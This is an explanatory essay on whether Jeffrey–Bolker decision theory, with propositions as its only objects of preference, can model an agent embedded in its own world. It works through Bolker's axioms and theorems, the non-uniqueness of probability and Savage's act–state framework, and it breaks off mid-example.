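# Can a decision theory whose only objects of preference are propositions model an agent inside its own world?

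## Background: agents that are part of the world they reason about

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, company or computer program, should choose given what it believes and values. Most decision theories describe the agent's acts and the world separately, then work out which act promises the best result. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory drops that separation. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey set it out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied much of its mathematics. Its only objects are propositions, which are anything the agent can think true or false, including claims about the agent itself. "It will rain" and "I will take my umbrella" are both propositions. The agent gives each proposition a probability and a desirability, which is the value to the agent of the news that the proposition is true.

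Some philosophers think this makes the theory a good model of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. So do some researchers in agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that studies what an agent is and how one could reason well. Their opponents think that acts need separate treatment, or that an agent can keep a utility function over whole worlds.

### Expected utility

Both camps start from expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains it with the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. There are two possible acts and two possible states of the weather. Each combination of an act and a state gives an outcome, and each outcome has a utility, a number that measures how much the walker wants it.

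| | It rains (probability 0.6) | It does not rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities in its row, each multiplied by the probability of its column. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

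The utilities carry more information than a ranking. Suppose that being dry but encumbered is worth 4, being wet 2, and being dry and free 8. The walker ranks the three outcomes as before, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so the advice changes to leaving it.

The table includes a probability for rain but none for the walker's taking the umbrella. Whoever drew up the table has also already decided that she can do only these two things, and that rain is the only feature of the world worth distinguishing.

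### Agents outside and inside their environment

The table works well enough for a decision about a walk, but it becomes strange once the walker thinks of herself as a physical thing whose choice is one more event in the world she is trying to predict. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with two characters.

Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

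Emmy is an agent inside the environment she wants to improve. She has no function that takes her possible actions as inputs and gives their outcomes, and whichever action she takes is itself a fact about the world. She will take only one action, so it is unclear what it means to say that it was better than the others. She is also smaller than her environment, so she cannot store an accurate and detailed model of it.

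Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic because they are separate from their environment and interact with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. In the philosophy doctoral dissertation *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, Herrmann (2023) finds this common picture in the best-known artificial intelligence textbook, which defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors.

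AIXI, an idealized agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is the purest case. At each step it outputs an action and receives an observation and a reward. It does not know which environment it faces, so it considers all the computable ones, meaning every program that could turn its actions into observations and rewards. A program ℓ bits long gets the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so simpler environments count for more. AIXI discards the programs that do not fit its history, then takes the first action of the plan with the highest weighted total reward up to a fixed horizon.

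Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment. But AIXI is not itself computable, so it is not among the environments it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning among several agents, explains the consequence in an appendix for a slightly wider class, the environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. AIXI falls outside that class too, so if the world contains a second AIXI, the true environment is one that the first never considered. Any guarantee that assumes the true environment is in the class then no longer applies, though this does not prove that AIXI would do badly.

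An embedded agent such as Emmy differs from AIXI in four ways. It has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about and improve itself, and it is made of parts similar to those of everything else. Demski and Garrabrant caution that these traits are interconnected. For instance, a large enough environment might contain copies of the agent, which would make it unclear which events count as the agent's own output.

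Emmy's size raises a question about limited computing power, which Herrmann separates from his own question. One way to bring decision theory closer to nature is to study bounded agents, whose reasoning must be computable or must not use too much energy. Another is to study an agent who sees herself as part of nature, and to ask how she can also see herself as making decisions. Herrmann takes the second approach and assumes an ideally rational agent with no limits on her reasoning. This assumption isolates the problem, although it looks odd in a project about natural agents. With a faster computer, Emmy could model the weather better, but she still wouldn't know how to think about an action that she is already certain she will not take.

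Herrmann acknowledges that his question covers only part of embedded agency. A theory that fully answers it could still be useless to any agent of finite size.

### The view from nowhere

Alexei is outside the thing he is thinking about, whereas Emmy is part of it. The usual name for the view from outside is "the view from nowhere", which the philosopher Thomas Nagel made the title of a 1986 book. Nagel (1979), in *The Limits of Objectivity*, had already described how people arrive at it. They first notice that their perceptions come from things acting on their bodies. They then realise that the same things also act on other objects and could exist with nobody to perceive them, so their real nature need not resemble how they look. Finally, they try to conceive of that nature without reference to any perceiver. The result is a conception of the world as having no centre and no privileged position.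 The philosopher Bernard Williams called this the "absolute conception", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* explains.

Nagel admired this method but denied that it could be complete, because it leaves out the points of view from which it started. In *A Passion for the Beyond*, a review of Nagel's book, Williams says the book's unifying problem is how to combine the outlook of a person inside the world with an objective view of that same world, including that person.

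In decision theory the phrase has a narrower use. Abram Demski's essay *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) applies it to the idea that beliefs are ultimately about complete physical configurations of the universe. Nagel's reasons do not automatically carry over, because they concern consciousness, and a theory of choice might use complete physical descriptions harmlessly. An outside viewpoint becomes a problem when the theory needs it and the agent does not have it. Detachment alone is not a problem, since a person inside the world can step back, and Emmy can believe that the world has no centre.

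That can happen in three places. One is the use of complete worlds, which are descriptions that settle every question the agent could ask. Many theories begin with the set of all such worlds and treat a proposition as a set of them. On some theories, the value of everything else derives from the value of worlds. The walker has views about rain and umbrellas but has never surveyed a whole world, and it is fair to ask why her preferences should depend on her being able to.

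Another is the separation of acts from the world. The umbrella table puts the walker's acts in the rows and states of the world in the columns, and gives her beliefs only about the columns. As the table represents her, she can form expectations about the weather but not about her own acts, though a spectator could form expectations about both.

The modeller's choice of options and language is harder to notice. An option is a proposition that the agent can make true by choosing to, and someone has to specify which propositions are options. Herrmann finds this gap in Jeffrey's own theory, where options are "simply stipulated, from the outside". He allows that this could mean either that the modeller imposes the decision problem or that the agent works out her options by some process that the model omits. Language raises a similar difficulty. A review beneath *An Orthodox Case Against Utility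 Functions* objects that a full solution would have to explain what language the agent's propositions are built in and how observations change their desirability.

### Richness and austerity

Herrmann proposes two requirements for a decision theory that describes an agent from her own point of view.

Richness is the requirement that the model contain everything the agent reasons about, including herself. It requires both that the agent take the same attitudes, belief and desire, towards propositions about herself as towards any other proposition, and that the model include all of her reasoning. If the walker wonders whether she will forget her umbrella, the model needs a probability for her forgetting it, and if she works out which acts are open to her, the model must include that reasoning too.

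Austerity is the requirement that the model contain only what the agent thinks possible. Suppose the walker is certain that carrying an umbrella cannot start a war. A theory violates austerity if it requires her to say how much she would like it if carrying one did start a war.

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an online essay that builds on Herrmann's terms, uses the name "subjective naturalism" for the view that a decision theory should meet both requirements. It also gives a formal version of austerity, which leaves out every event with probability zero. A reader objected in a comment that when there are infinitely many possibilities, an event with probability zero can still happen. For example, each exact value of a continuous quantity may have probability zero, yet the quantity has one of those values. The formal version therefore suits a model whose propositions are ranges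 of values, each with positive probability, better than one that contains every exact value.

Both requirements are subjective in that they depend on how the agent believes the world works, not on the true physics. Her model should include angels if she thinks they may exist, and leave out magic if she is sure there is none. She need not believe that the world is deterministic or hold any particular view of natural law. The standard is therefore easier to meet than the word "naturalism" suggests, and a theory can meet it even when the agent is badly wrong about herself.

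The two requirements do not rule out every outside viewpoint. They count against a table that gives the agent no beliefs about her own acts, and against options that do not come from her reasoning. They do not obviously count against complete worlds that the agent herself thinks possible, so the case against those needs a separate argument. Herrmann himself uses a set of "personally possible worlds" when he introduces probability.

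### Frameworks and decision rules

People use "decision theory" to mean either a framework that represents an agent's beliefs and values, or a decision rule that specifies which option to choose given those beliefs and values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the subject as a theory of beliefs and desires as much as a theory of choice.

The Jeffrey-Bolker framework is compatible with several decision rules, as *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* stresses. Jeffrey's own rule was evidential, meaning that the agent chooses the option whose truth would be the best news. Under a causal rule, the agent chooses based on what the option would bring about. Both rules lead to the same choice about the umbrella as long as the walker does not treat her own choice as a sign of the weather. They can lead to different choices when an act is evidence for something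 it does not cause. Rejecting Jeffrey's rule for that reason does not by itself count against his framework.

### The main positions

Herrmann holds that the Jeffrey–Bolker framework satisfies austerity and comes close to richness. To close the gap, he adds an account of control, on which an agent takes something to be up to her when her probabilities for the alternatives follow their desirability. Demski also favours the framework, because it lets an agent value events without first valuing whole worlds. His final position, however, relies more on logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to claims that one has not yet proved or refuted.

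Demski opposes the view, which he calls reductive utility, that an agent's utility is a computable function of complete physical worlds. The statistician Leonard Savage built the standard decision theory in economics on a strict division between acts, states and outcomes. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi object to Jeffrey's approach because they think a person deciding whether to do something should not assign a probability to doing it. Many causal decision theorists accept probabilities for acts but reject the evidential rule. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which the review of Demski's essay recommends, keeps the utility function but replaces ordinary expected values with a generalised kind.

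## How the Jeffrey–Bolker theory works

The theory's central theorem is slightly older than the theory. Bolker proved it in his doctoral dissertation and published it in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966). He had hoped to prove something useful for quantum mechanics but never came close, as he recalled in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*. He then interpreted the theorem for Jeffrey's purposes in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967). Jeffrey wrote in *Axiomatizing the logic of decision* (1978) that Bolker's earlier theorem had made *The Logic of Decision* possible.

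Bolker's theorem starts only from an agent's ranking of propositions, that is, which of any two she would rather learn is true. Bolker showed that if this ranking meets certain conditions, some assignment of probabilities and desirabilities reproduces it. He also worked out how many assignments do so, and there are more than in most decision theories.

### The propositions

The agent's propositions must form a Boolean algebra. If A and B belong to it, so do "not A" (¬A), "A and B" (A ∧ B) and "A or B" (A ∨ B). The algebra therefore contains the certain proposition ⊤, which is A ∨ ¬A, and the impossible proposition ⊥, which is A ∧ ¬A. If the walker can consider rain and can consider taking her umbrella, she can also consider taking her umbrella in the rain.

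The algebra must also be atomless, meaning that for every A other than ⊥ there is a B, also other than ⊥, that implies A and is not equivalent to it. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, illustrates this with a refreshing swim with friends. The swim may or may not bring on cramp, and a swimmer with cramp may or may not drown, so how much someone wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks cramp and drowning are. In an atomless algebra, propositions can always be divided further in this way, so no proposition is a final outcome whose value is independent of her beliefs. Whether this also removes complete worlds from the theory is a further question.

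Finally, the algebra must be complete, meaning that any set of its propositions, even an infinite one, has a disjunction and a conjunction in the algebra. One of the axioms below concerns limits of infinite sequences, and completeness guarantees that these limits exist.

A spinner on a dial gives a simple model of this algebra. Each proposition is that the pointer stops in a certain region of the dial. Any region with some width can be cut into smaller ones that also have width, so the algebra has no atoms. Two regions count as the same proposition if they differ only by a set of zero width, so the algebra has no separate proposition that the pointer stops at one exact point.

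An atomless algebra has infinitely many members, so it is an idealisation for any finite agent. Fishburn's survey of theories of this kind lists a finite version that Domotor published in 1978.

### The axioms of preference

A ≽ B means that the agent would be at least as glad to learn A as to learn B. A ≻ B means that she would be gladder to learn A, and A ≈ B means that she is indifferent. She ranks every proposition except ⊥, because nobody could learn that ⊥ is true. The ranking has to meet four conditions.

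The ordering axiom requires the ranking to be complete (for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A) and transitive (if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C).

The continuity axiom requires that as a sequence of propositions approaches a limit, their places in the preference ranking approach the limit's place. Let A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on be a sequence in which each proposition implies the next, and let A* be the disjunction of them all. If B ≻ A* ≻ C, then B ≻ Aₙ ≻ C from some point in the sequence onwards. The same must hold when each proposition is instead implied by the next and A* is the conjunction of them all.

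The averaging axiom concerns any A and B that cannot both be true:

- if A ≻ B, then A ≻ (A ∨ B) ≻ B;
- if A ≈ B, then A ≈ (A ∨ B) ≈ B.

The news that one of two things is true ranks between the better and the worse of them. If the walker would rather win a raffle's first prize than its second, the news "I have won first or second prize" ranks between winning the first and winning the second.

Averaging also requires every proposition except ⊥ to have positive probability. Suppose A ≻ B and the agent gives B probability zero. Learning "A or B" would then be worth exactly as much to her as learning A, but Averaging requires it to be worth strictly less. According to Broome, Bolker defends the requirement by saying that an agent can leave anything she gives probability zero out of her algebra. For a single agent, this amounts to Herrmann's austerity requirement. Broome points out that it becomes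 a real assumption when several people share one algebra, because they must all give probability zero to the same things.

The impartiality axiom applies to mutually exclusive propositions A and B with A ≈ B. If (A ∨ C) ≈ (B ∨ C) for some C that excludes both and is not ranked equally with them, then (A ∨ D) ≈ (B ∨ D) for every D that excludes both.

This axiom lets us find out, without asking the agent about probability, when she considers two propositions equally probable. Suppose the walker would be equally glad of a red scarf or a blue scarf for her birthday, and much less glad of nothing. One friend tells her that she will get a red scarf or nothing, and another that she will get a blue scarf or nothing. If she thinks a red scarf more likely than a blue one, the first friend's news is better, because it makes her less likely to get nothing. She is indifferent between the two pieces of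 news only if she thinks the scarves equally likely. Getting nothing is the test proposition C in this example, and the axiom requires the test to give the same result with any other test proposition.

This explanation is circular. It assumes what the theorem is supposed to establish, that the walker values "a red scarf or nothing" at an average of the two possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. Herrmann calls it "kind of cheating" and notes that Jeffrey admitted in *The Logic of Decision* that the axiom builds in what he wanted to derive. Broome also finds the circularity unsatisfactory, but he shows that Savage's theory has the same fault. Savage tests whether two events are equally probable by offering a good prize on one and a bad prize on the other, then swapping the prizes. He postulates that the result must not depend on which prizes he uses, and the reason for accepting that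 postulate also comes from expected utility.

### From preferences to numbers

Bolker's existence theorem is as follows. If an agent's ranking of a complete atomless Boolean algebra satisfies the four axioms, there are a probability P and a signed measure v such that, for all A and B other than ⊥,

A ≽ B if and only if U(A) ≥ U(B), where U(A) = v(A) / P(A).

A measure gives each proposition a number, and when A and B exclude each other, the number for "A or B" is the sum of the numbers for A and for B. Probability is a measure. A signed measure may also take negative values. One such measure is v, where v(A) = P(A) × U(A), the probability of A times its desirability. It must take negative values if the agent dislikes some things strongly enough. Broome regards v as a convenient construction with no separate psychological meaning.

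The familiar rule for expected utility follows in a few lines. Take any partition, meaning a set of propositions S of which exactly one must be true. The propositions A ∧ S then divide A into parts that exclude one another, so

v(A) = Σ v(A ∧ S) = Σ P(A ∧ S) U(A ∧ S).

Dividing both sides by P(A), and writing P(S|A) for the probability of S given A, which is P(A ∧ S) / P(A), gives

U(A) = Σ P(S|A) U(A ∧ S).

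The sum leaves out any S incompatible with A. The desirability of A is therefore an average of the desirabilities of the ways A could be true, weighted by how likely each is if A is true.

The value v(A) is the same however the agent partitions A. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, calls this property partition invariance and thinks every reasonable theory of choice must have it. People facing real decisions divide the possibilities coarsely, and this formula gives them the same answer as a finer division would.

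The walker's table in the previous section had no probability for her taking the umbrella. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that she will take it, whatever the weather.

| | Probability P | Desirability U | v = P × U |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes it and it rains | 0.3 | 5 | 1.5 |
| She takes it and it stays dry | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 |
| She leaves it and it rains | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| She leaves it and it stays dry | 0.2 | 10 | 2.0 |

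The desirability of any proposition is the sum of v over the rows in which it is true, divided by the sum of their probabilities. Taking the umbrella has desirability 2.5 / 0.5 = 5 and leaving it has 2.0 / 0.5 = 4, as before. The same rule applies to propositions that are not acts. Rain has desirability 1.5 / 0.6 = 2.5, and "I take the umbrella or it rains" has 2.5 / 0.8 = 3.125.

The desirability of rain depends on what the walker expects to do. If she were 90 per cent sure of taking the umbrella, rain would have a desirability of 4.5 instead of 2.5, because she would probably stay dry. As Schwarz points out in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, probabilities affect desirabilities throughout Jeffrey's theory, and here they include the walker's probabilities for her own acts.

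"Or" works differently from a gamble, since each proposition keeps the probability the agent already gives it. Herrmann shows this with a case built from an example of Jeffrey's. An agent who would rather receive a billion dollars than have fine weather next week can still prefer learning "there will be a nuclear war or fine weather" to learning "there will be a nuclear war or I will receive a billion dollars". The money is so unlikely that "war or money" is almost the same news as "war". Suppose war has desirability −100 and probability 0.01, fine weather 1 and 0.5, and the money 10 and 0.0001, and that no two of them can happen together. "War or fine weather" then has a desirability of about −1, and "war or money" about −99.

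Other theories have an axiom called independence, which forbids reversals of this kind for gambles whose probabilities the theorist chooses. Many people have criticised independence. Averaging is much weaker, and Broome counts this as an advantage of Jeffrey and Bolker's approach.

### How much work impartiality does

Bolker later asked what would be left of the theory without its least transparent axiom. For a number x and a proposition A, he considered the quantity

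J(x, A) = xP(A) − v(A),

which equals P(A) × (x − U(A)) and is therefore zero exactly when x is the desirability of A. If the agent's ranking satisfies averaging and suitable continuity conditions, but perhaps not impartiality, there is still some function J that behaves similarly. For each x it is a signed measure, and for each A it rises with x and crosses zero once. The crossing points reproduce the ranking. But J need not split into a probability and a value, and Bolker proved that it does so exactly when the ranking is impartial. He challenged decision theorists to find a use for the more general rankings.

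Bolker (1998), in notes for a talk also titled *The Logic of Decision*, compared impartiality to the parallel postulate in geometry and called it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". This remark from the man who proved the theorem is awkward for Jeffrey, who thought the chief virtue of his theory was that it didn't need gambles. Impartiality does supply the structure that gambles supply in other theories, but it uses only disjunctions of propositions the agent already entertains. The walker doesn't have to imagine a coin whose fall controls the weather, which is what Jeffrey objected to in gambles.

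One can also avoid the four axioms altogether. A reader of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* proposed in a comment to start with the ordinary laws of probability and add the desirability equation itself as an axiom:

U(A ∨ B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)], when A and B exclude each other.

We can also set U(⊤) = 0, so that news the agent is already certain of has zero utility. Then U(¬A) = −U(A) × P(A) / P(¬A), so if A is good news, ¬A is bad news, and for a given U(A), ¬A is worse the more likely A was.

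This is much simpler, and it does not treat preference as more basic than belief. But it takes the agent's probabilities and desirabilities as given, so it provides no way to discover them. Bolker's approach at least starts from the agent's preferences, which an observer might find out.

### When different beliefs fit the same preferences

That route does not lead to a single answer. Bolker's uniqueness theorem states that P and v represent the same preferences as another pair, P′ and v′, if and only if

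v′ = av + bP and P′ = cv + dP

for some numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions:

- ad − bc > 0, which keeps the ranking from turning upside down;
- cv(⊤) + d = 1, which gives the certain proposition a probability of 1;
- cv(A) + dP(A) > 0 for every A other than ⊥, which keeps probabilities positive.

The new desirability is U′ = (aU + b) / (cU + d). If c is zero, then d is 1, the probabilities stay the same, and the desirabilities change only in their zero point and unit, as in a conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Most decision theories allow this change. If c is not zero, the probabilities change as well.

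Suppose an agent is certain that exactly one of A and B is true and thinks them equally likely. She gives A a desirability of 1 and B −1. Nothing else matters to her, so every more specific way for A to be true is also worth 1, and every more specific way for B to be true is worth −1. Let a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1.

| | P | U | v | P′ | U′ | v′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2/3 | 0.5 |
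| B | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −2 | −0.5 |

All three conditions hold. For instance, ad − bc is 1, and since v(⊤) = 0, the new probabilities add up to 1. On the original numbers, A and B are equally likely, and A is as good as B is bad. On the new numbers, A is three times as likely as B, and B is three times as bad as A is good. Yet the ranking of propositions is the same on both, because U′ = U / (0.5U + 1), which rises whenever U rises. For example, the mixed proposition "B is true, or A is true and a fair coin lands heads" has a desirability of −1/3 on the original numbers and −0.4 on the new ones, and on both it falls between B and ⊤.

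Any other probability for A strictly between 0 and 1 fits the agent's preferences as well as 0.75 does, because in this example c can be any number between −1 and 1, and P′(A) is (1 + c) / 2. With c = 0.98, she is 99 per cent sure of A and values it at about 0.5, while B has a desirability of −50.

Her preferences do settle some probabilities. If we set U(⊤) = 0, the new probability of any proposition X is P(X) × (1 + cU(X)). If X has a desirability of zero, such as the result of a coin toss unrelated to A or B, its probability does not change. If two propositions are equally desirable, the ratio of their probabilities, which the scarf test measures, also stays the same. The test cannot compare the probability of a proposition she wants with that of one she does not.

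### Demski's picture

Demski draws this as a diagram in *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex*, where he credits the idea to his colleague Scott Garrabrant and an earlier observation to Vladimir Nesov. He represents each proposition as an arrow from the origin. The arrow's horizontal length is the proposition's probability, and its height is probability times desirability, which Bolker calls v, so its slope is the desirability. If two propositions exclude each other, placing their arrows end to end gives the arrow for their disjunction.

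The agent's preferences depend only on which arrows are steeper, so rotating the whole diagram about the origin preserves the ranking as long as every arrow still points to the right. Demski calls this a Jeffrey–Bolker rotation. It moves some of what looked like value into probability, or the reverse.

His example is a traveller at a fork who thinks two possible worlds are equally likely. In the Left World, the left path leads to a golden city (desirability 1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In the Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village (0.5) and the left path to a swamp (−0.5). She thinks she is equally likely to take either path in each world, so learning which path she takes would not tell her which world she is in. Going left has a desirability of 0.25 and going right −0.25, so she goes left.

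Rotating the diagram by 30 degrees leaves the traveller's preferences unchanged, so she still prefers left. But the probability of the Right World is now about 0.75 if she goes left and about 0.31 if she goes right. With the same preferences, she now treats her own choice as strong evidence about which world she is in.

One reader asked how merely rotating a diagram could make an action correlate with a hidden fact, and suspected that the picture did not suit decision-making. Demski agreed that the correlation was weird but said it followed from the axioms. He thought theories with axioms strong enough to exclude it, such as Savage's, were "cheating".

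An observer who knows only the traveller's ranking cannot tell whether she thinks she faces a choice on which evidential and causal decision rules disagree.

Another commenter found the idea less strange and pointed to finance. Traders often price assets with "risk-neutral" probabilities, which give bad outcomes more weight than anyone's actual forecast does. The resulting prices are the same as if investors used realistic probabilities and disliked risk. This is a good analogy for how a change in probabilities can offset a change in values, but traders know that the risk-neutral numbers are not their forecasts. They have other evidence about their own beliefs, and the question for the Jeffrey–Bolker theory is whether an observer may use such evidence too.

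### Ways to make probability unique

One repair needs no new evidence. It assumes that the agent's desirabilities have no upper or lower limit. To keep every probability positive, cU + d must be positive for every value of U. Under this assumption, that is possible only when c is zero, so the probabilities cannot change. In Demski's diagram, some arrows already point almost straight up and others almost straight down, so turning the diagram even slightly would push one of them past the vertical. If only one limit is missing, the probabilities can still change, because, as Broome notes, suitable new numbers can restore that limit.

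Broome and Joyce disagree about whether a sensible agent could have such preferences. Joyce thinks there are compelling reasons to think not, such as the St. Petersburg paradox. It concerns a game whose prizes double each time their probability halves, so its expected value is infinite. Broome replies that constructing this game requires attaching chosen probabilities to the prizes. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory does not allow that, since propositions have the probabilities the agent already gives them. An agent could have propositions of ever greater desirability as long as their probabilities shrank quickly enough.

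Broome's reply shows that unbounded desirability is consistent with the theory, but it gives no reason to think anyone's desirabilities are unbounded. Broome also complains that nobody has explained in plain terms what unbounded preferences are like, and he finds Jeffrey's exact condition for them "intuitively opaque". An observer who assumed unbounded desirability just to get a unique probability would be attributing it to the agent for mathematical convenience.

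Joyce prefers to use the agent's beliefs directly, so he supplements her preference ranking with a confidence ranking, which orders propositions by how likely she thinks they are. Bruno de Finetti had proposed that such a ranking must be complete and transitive, that it must put ⊤ at least as high as ⊥, and that adding the same alternative to two propositions, when it is incompatible with both, must not change their order. Villegas proved in 1964 that exactly one probability fits the ranking if it also meets a continuity condition and every possible proposition can be divided further. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, uses an extension of Bolker's theorem along these lines. The probability is then unique, and the utility is unique up to the choice of a zero and a unit.

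In the worked case, one fact about the agent's confidence is enough to fix c. Every set of numbers that fits her preferences assigns a probability of 0.5 to heads on an irrelevant fair coin. If she is exactly as confident of A as of heads, A must also have probability 0.5, so c must be zero.

Herrmann reports that the philosopher Arif Ahmed (2014) also obtains a unique probability from a slightly weaker assumption. Ahmed assumes only that the agent can judge herself equally confident of two propositions, and he places some conditions on these judgements.

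In their repairs, Joyce and Ahmed give up on deriving belief from preference, and Joyce thinks that theorists in general should. He argues that rival theories that seem to succeed do so by assuming that agents have preferences over implausibly many prospects. Even these theories derive probability from preference indirectly. According to *Qualitative grounds of quantitative probability*, theorems such as Savage's first derive a ranking of confidence from preferences, and the probability is unique only relative to that ranking.

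### Reading beliefs off preferences

Inferring an agent's beliefs from its preferences is difficult even before we consider the uniqueness theorem, because the theory's preferences are about news, and an observer can learn them only in part from choices. The walker cannot choose the weather, so nobody can watch her choose between rain and sunshine. Broome also distinguishes two senses of "prefer". In one sense, people prefer what they ought to choose, and in the other, what it would be better for them to have happen. He thinks the theory fits the second. An observer who sees only choices must assume something about the agent's decision rule to infer preferences in that sense.

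Even an observer who knew the agent's whole preference ranking could not check that her beliefs are coherent. Joyce proved that if her preferences are bounded, they can satisfy every condition on preference while her beliefs fit no probability function. In the worked case, the agent could be more confident of A than of heads, and also more confident of B than of tails. No probability function allows this, because A and B are the only two possibilities, as are heads and tails. But her preferences do not determine whether she is more confident of A or of heads, so the observer could not detect the incoherence from them.

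Joyce argues, I think rightly, that a rational agent can have beliefs that her preferences don't settle. Otherwise, someone could form more opinions just by caring more strongly about good and bad outcomes. His example is a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire. She has no preferences from which to infer her beliefs, but she can still think some events unlikely and treat one thing as evidence for another.

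A reply in the discussion below *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* describes the non-uniqueness of the agent's probabilities as a form of imprecision built into the framework. This fairly describes what the observer knows, but it can badly misdescribe the agent. Someone who is exactly as confident of A as of a fair coin landing heads has a precise belief about A, even though her preferences fit every probability for A between 0 and 1.

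Demski counts the looseness in the framework's favour. In a later comment on his essay, he writes that the framework requires only preferences that fit an agent's current beliefs. A theory that begins with gambles takes their probabilities as given and requires her to judge any combination of them. He thinks the freedom to shift between probability and value reflects how subjective probability really is. Another commenter on the essay prefers to justify probabilities first, through conditions on belief alone, and then introduce utility. This is close to Joyce's position and is compatible with the framework, since the confidence ranking covers the same propositions as the preference ranking.

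This need not be a problem for the agent herself if she has beliefs as well as preferences. The walker does not have to infer how likely she thinks rain is from how much she would dislike hearing about it. But a modeller who knows only her preferences must get the number c from outside if it does not come from her beliefs.

The choice matters for Herrmann's account of control, which depends on whether the agent's probabilities follow desirability. In the worked case, the original numbers make A and B equally likely, while the new numbers give A, the better alternative, a probability of 0.75. Her probabilities therefore favour the better alternative only under the new numbers. The same preferences could belong to an agent who sees A as partly up to her or to one who does not. Herrmann assumes conditions that make the probability unique, and he leaves open how far his account depends on them.

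## The case for keeping acts and states apart, and the case against

Someone who knows all of an agent's preferences over propositions may still be unable to work out how likely she thinks good and bad news are. Leonard Savage's theory avoids this problem. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, only one probability function represents her as maximising expected utility. To get this result, he strictly separated what the agent can do, how the world might be and what she ends up with.

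### Savage's framework

One of Savage's examples is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten.

| | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, and five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer first | six-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash |
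| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, and one good egg wasted | five-egg omelette |

As in the umbrella table, the rows are acts, the columns are states and the cells are outcomes, which Savage calls "consequences". The cook has beliefs about the states and desires about the outcomes, and she chooses among the acts. Formally, an act is a function from states to outcomes, so it consists only of the outcome it would give in each state. Schipper's *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's definition of a state as a description of the world so complete that anyone who knew it to be true would know the consequences of every action.

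Savage infers the cook's beliefs from her choices. Suppose a friend offers her a choice between two bets, one that pays £10 if the egg is good and one that pays £10 if it is rotten. If she prefers the first bet, she thinks the egg is more likely to be good than rotten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Savage used this kind of preference to define what it is to think one event more likely than another.

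To turn such comparisons into numbers, he assumes that the states can always be divided more finely, for instance by the results of coin tosses. Perhaps the cook would rather bet that the egg is good than bet on at least one head in three tosses of a fair coin, but would rather bet on at least one head in four tosses than on the egg. Her probability that the egg is good then lies between 7/8 and 15/16, and longer series of tosses would narrow the range.

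This works because the same £10 can be attached to either event. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, the news that the egg is good has whatever value the cook places on a good egg, and nobody can replace that value with another. Broome reports that Bolker and Jeffrey explained the difference in much the same way, saying that other theories can determine probabilities more tightly because they start from a richer body of preferences.

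Under Savage's sure-thing principle, an agent's preference between two acts depends only on the states in which their outcomes differ. Under another of his axioms, state neutrality, an outcome is equally good in whichever state it occurs.

### What the separation is good for

The cook's table leaves out almost everything, including how likely she is to break the egg, and she loses nothing. Broome accepts that in such practical problems people can often distinguish outcomes, which have value in their own right, from prospects, whose value depends on what may follow. He takes seriously the objection that nobody can maintain this distinction in principle, but the cook only needs to draw it in practice.

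An observer can also, at least in theory, watch the choices that Savage relies on, whereas preferences about news are harder to observe. Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, emphasises that for Savage, to prefer one act to another is to be disposed to choose it if those two were the only acts available.

Keeping acts and states apart also clearly distinguishes what the agent controls from what she does not. Broome shows why this matters with a case from the philosopher David Lewis. You and your twin each decide whether to act nice or nasty. If you both act nice, you get 5 each, and if you both act nasty, you get 1 each. If only one of you acts nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets nothing. You care only about your own payoff. You cannot influence your twin, but the two of you think so alike that you are 90 per cent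 sure she will do whatever you do.

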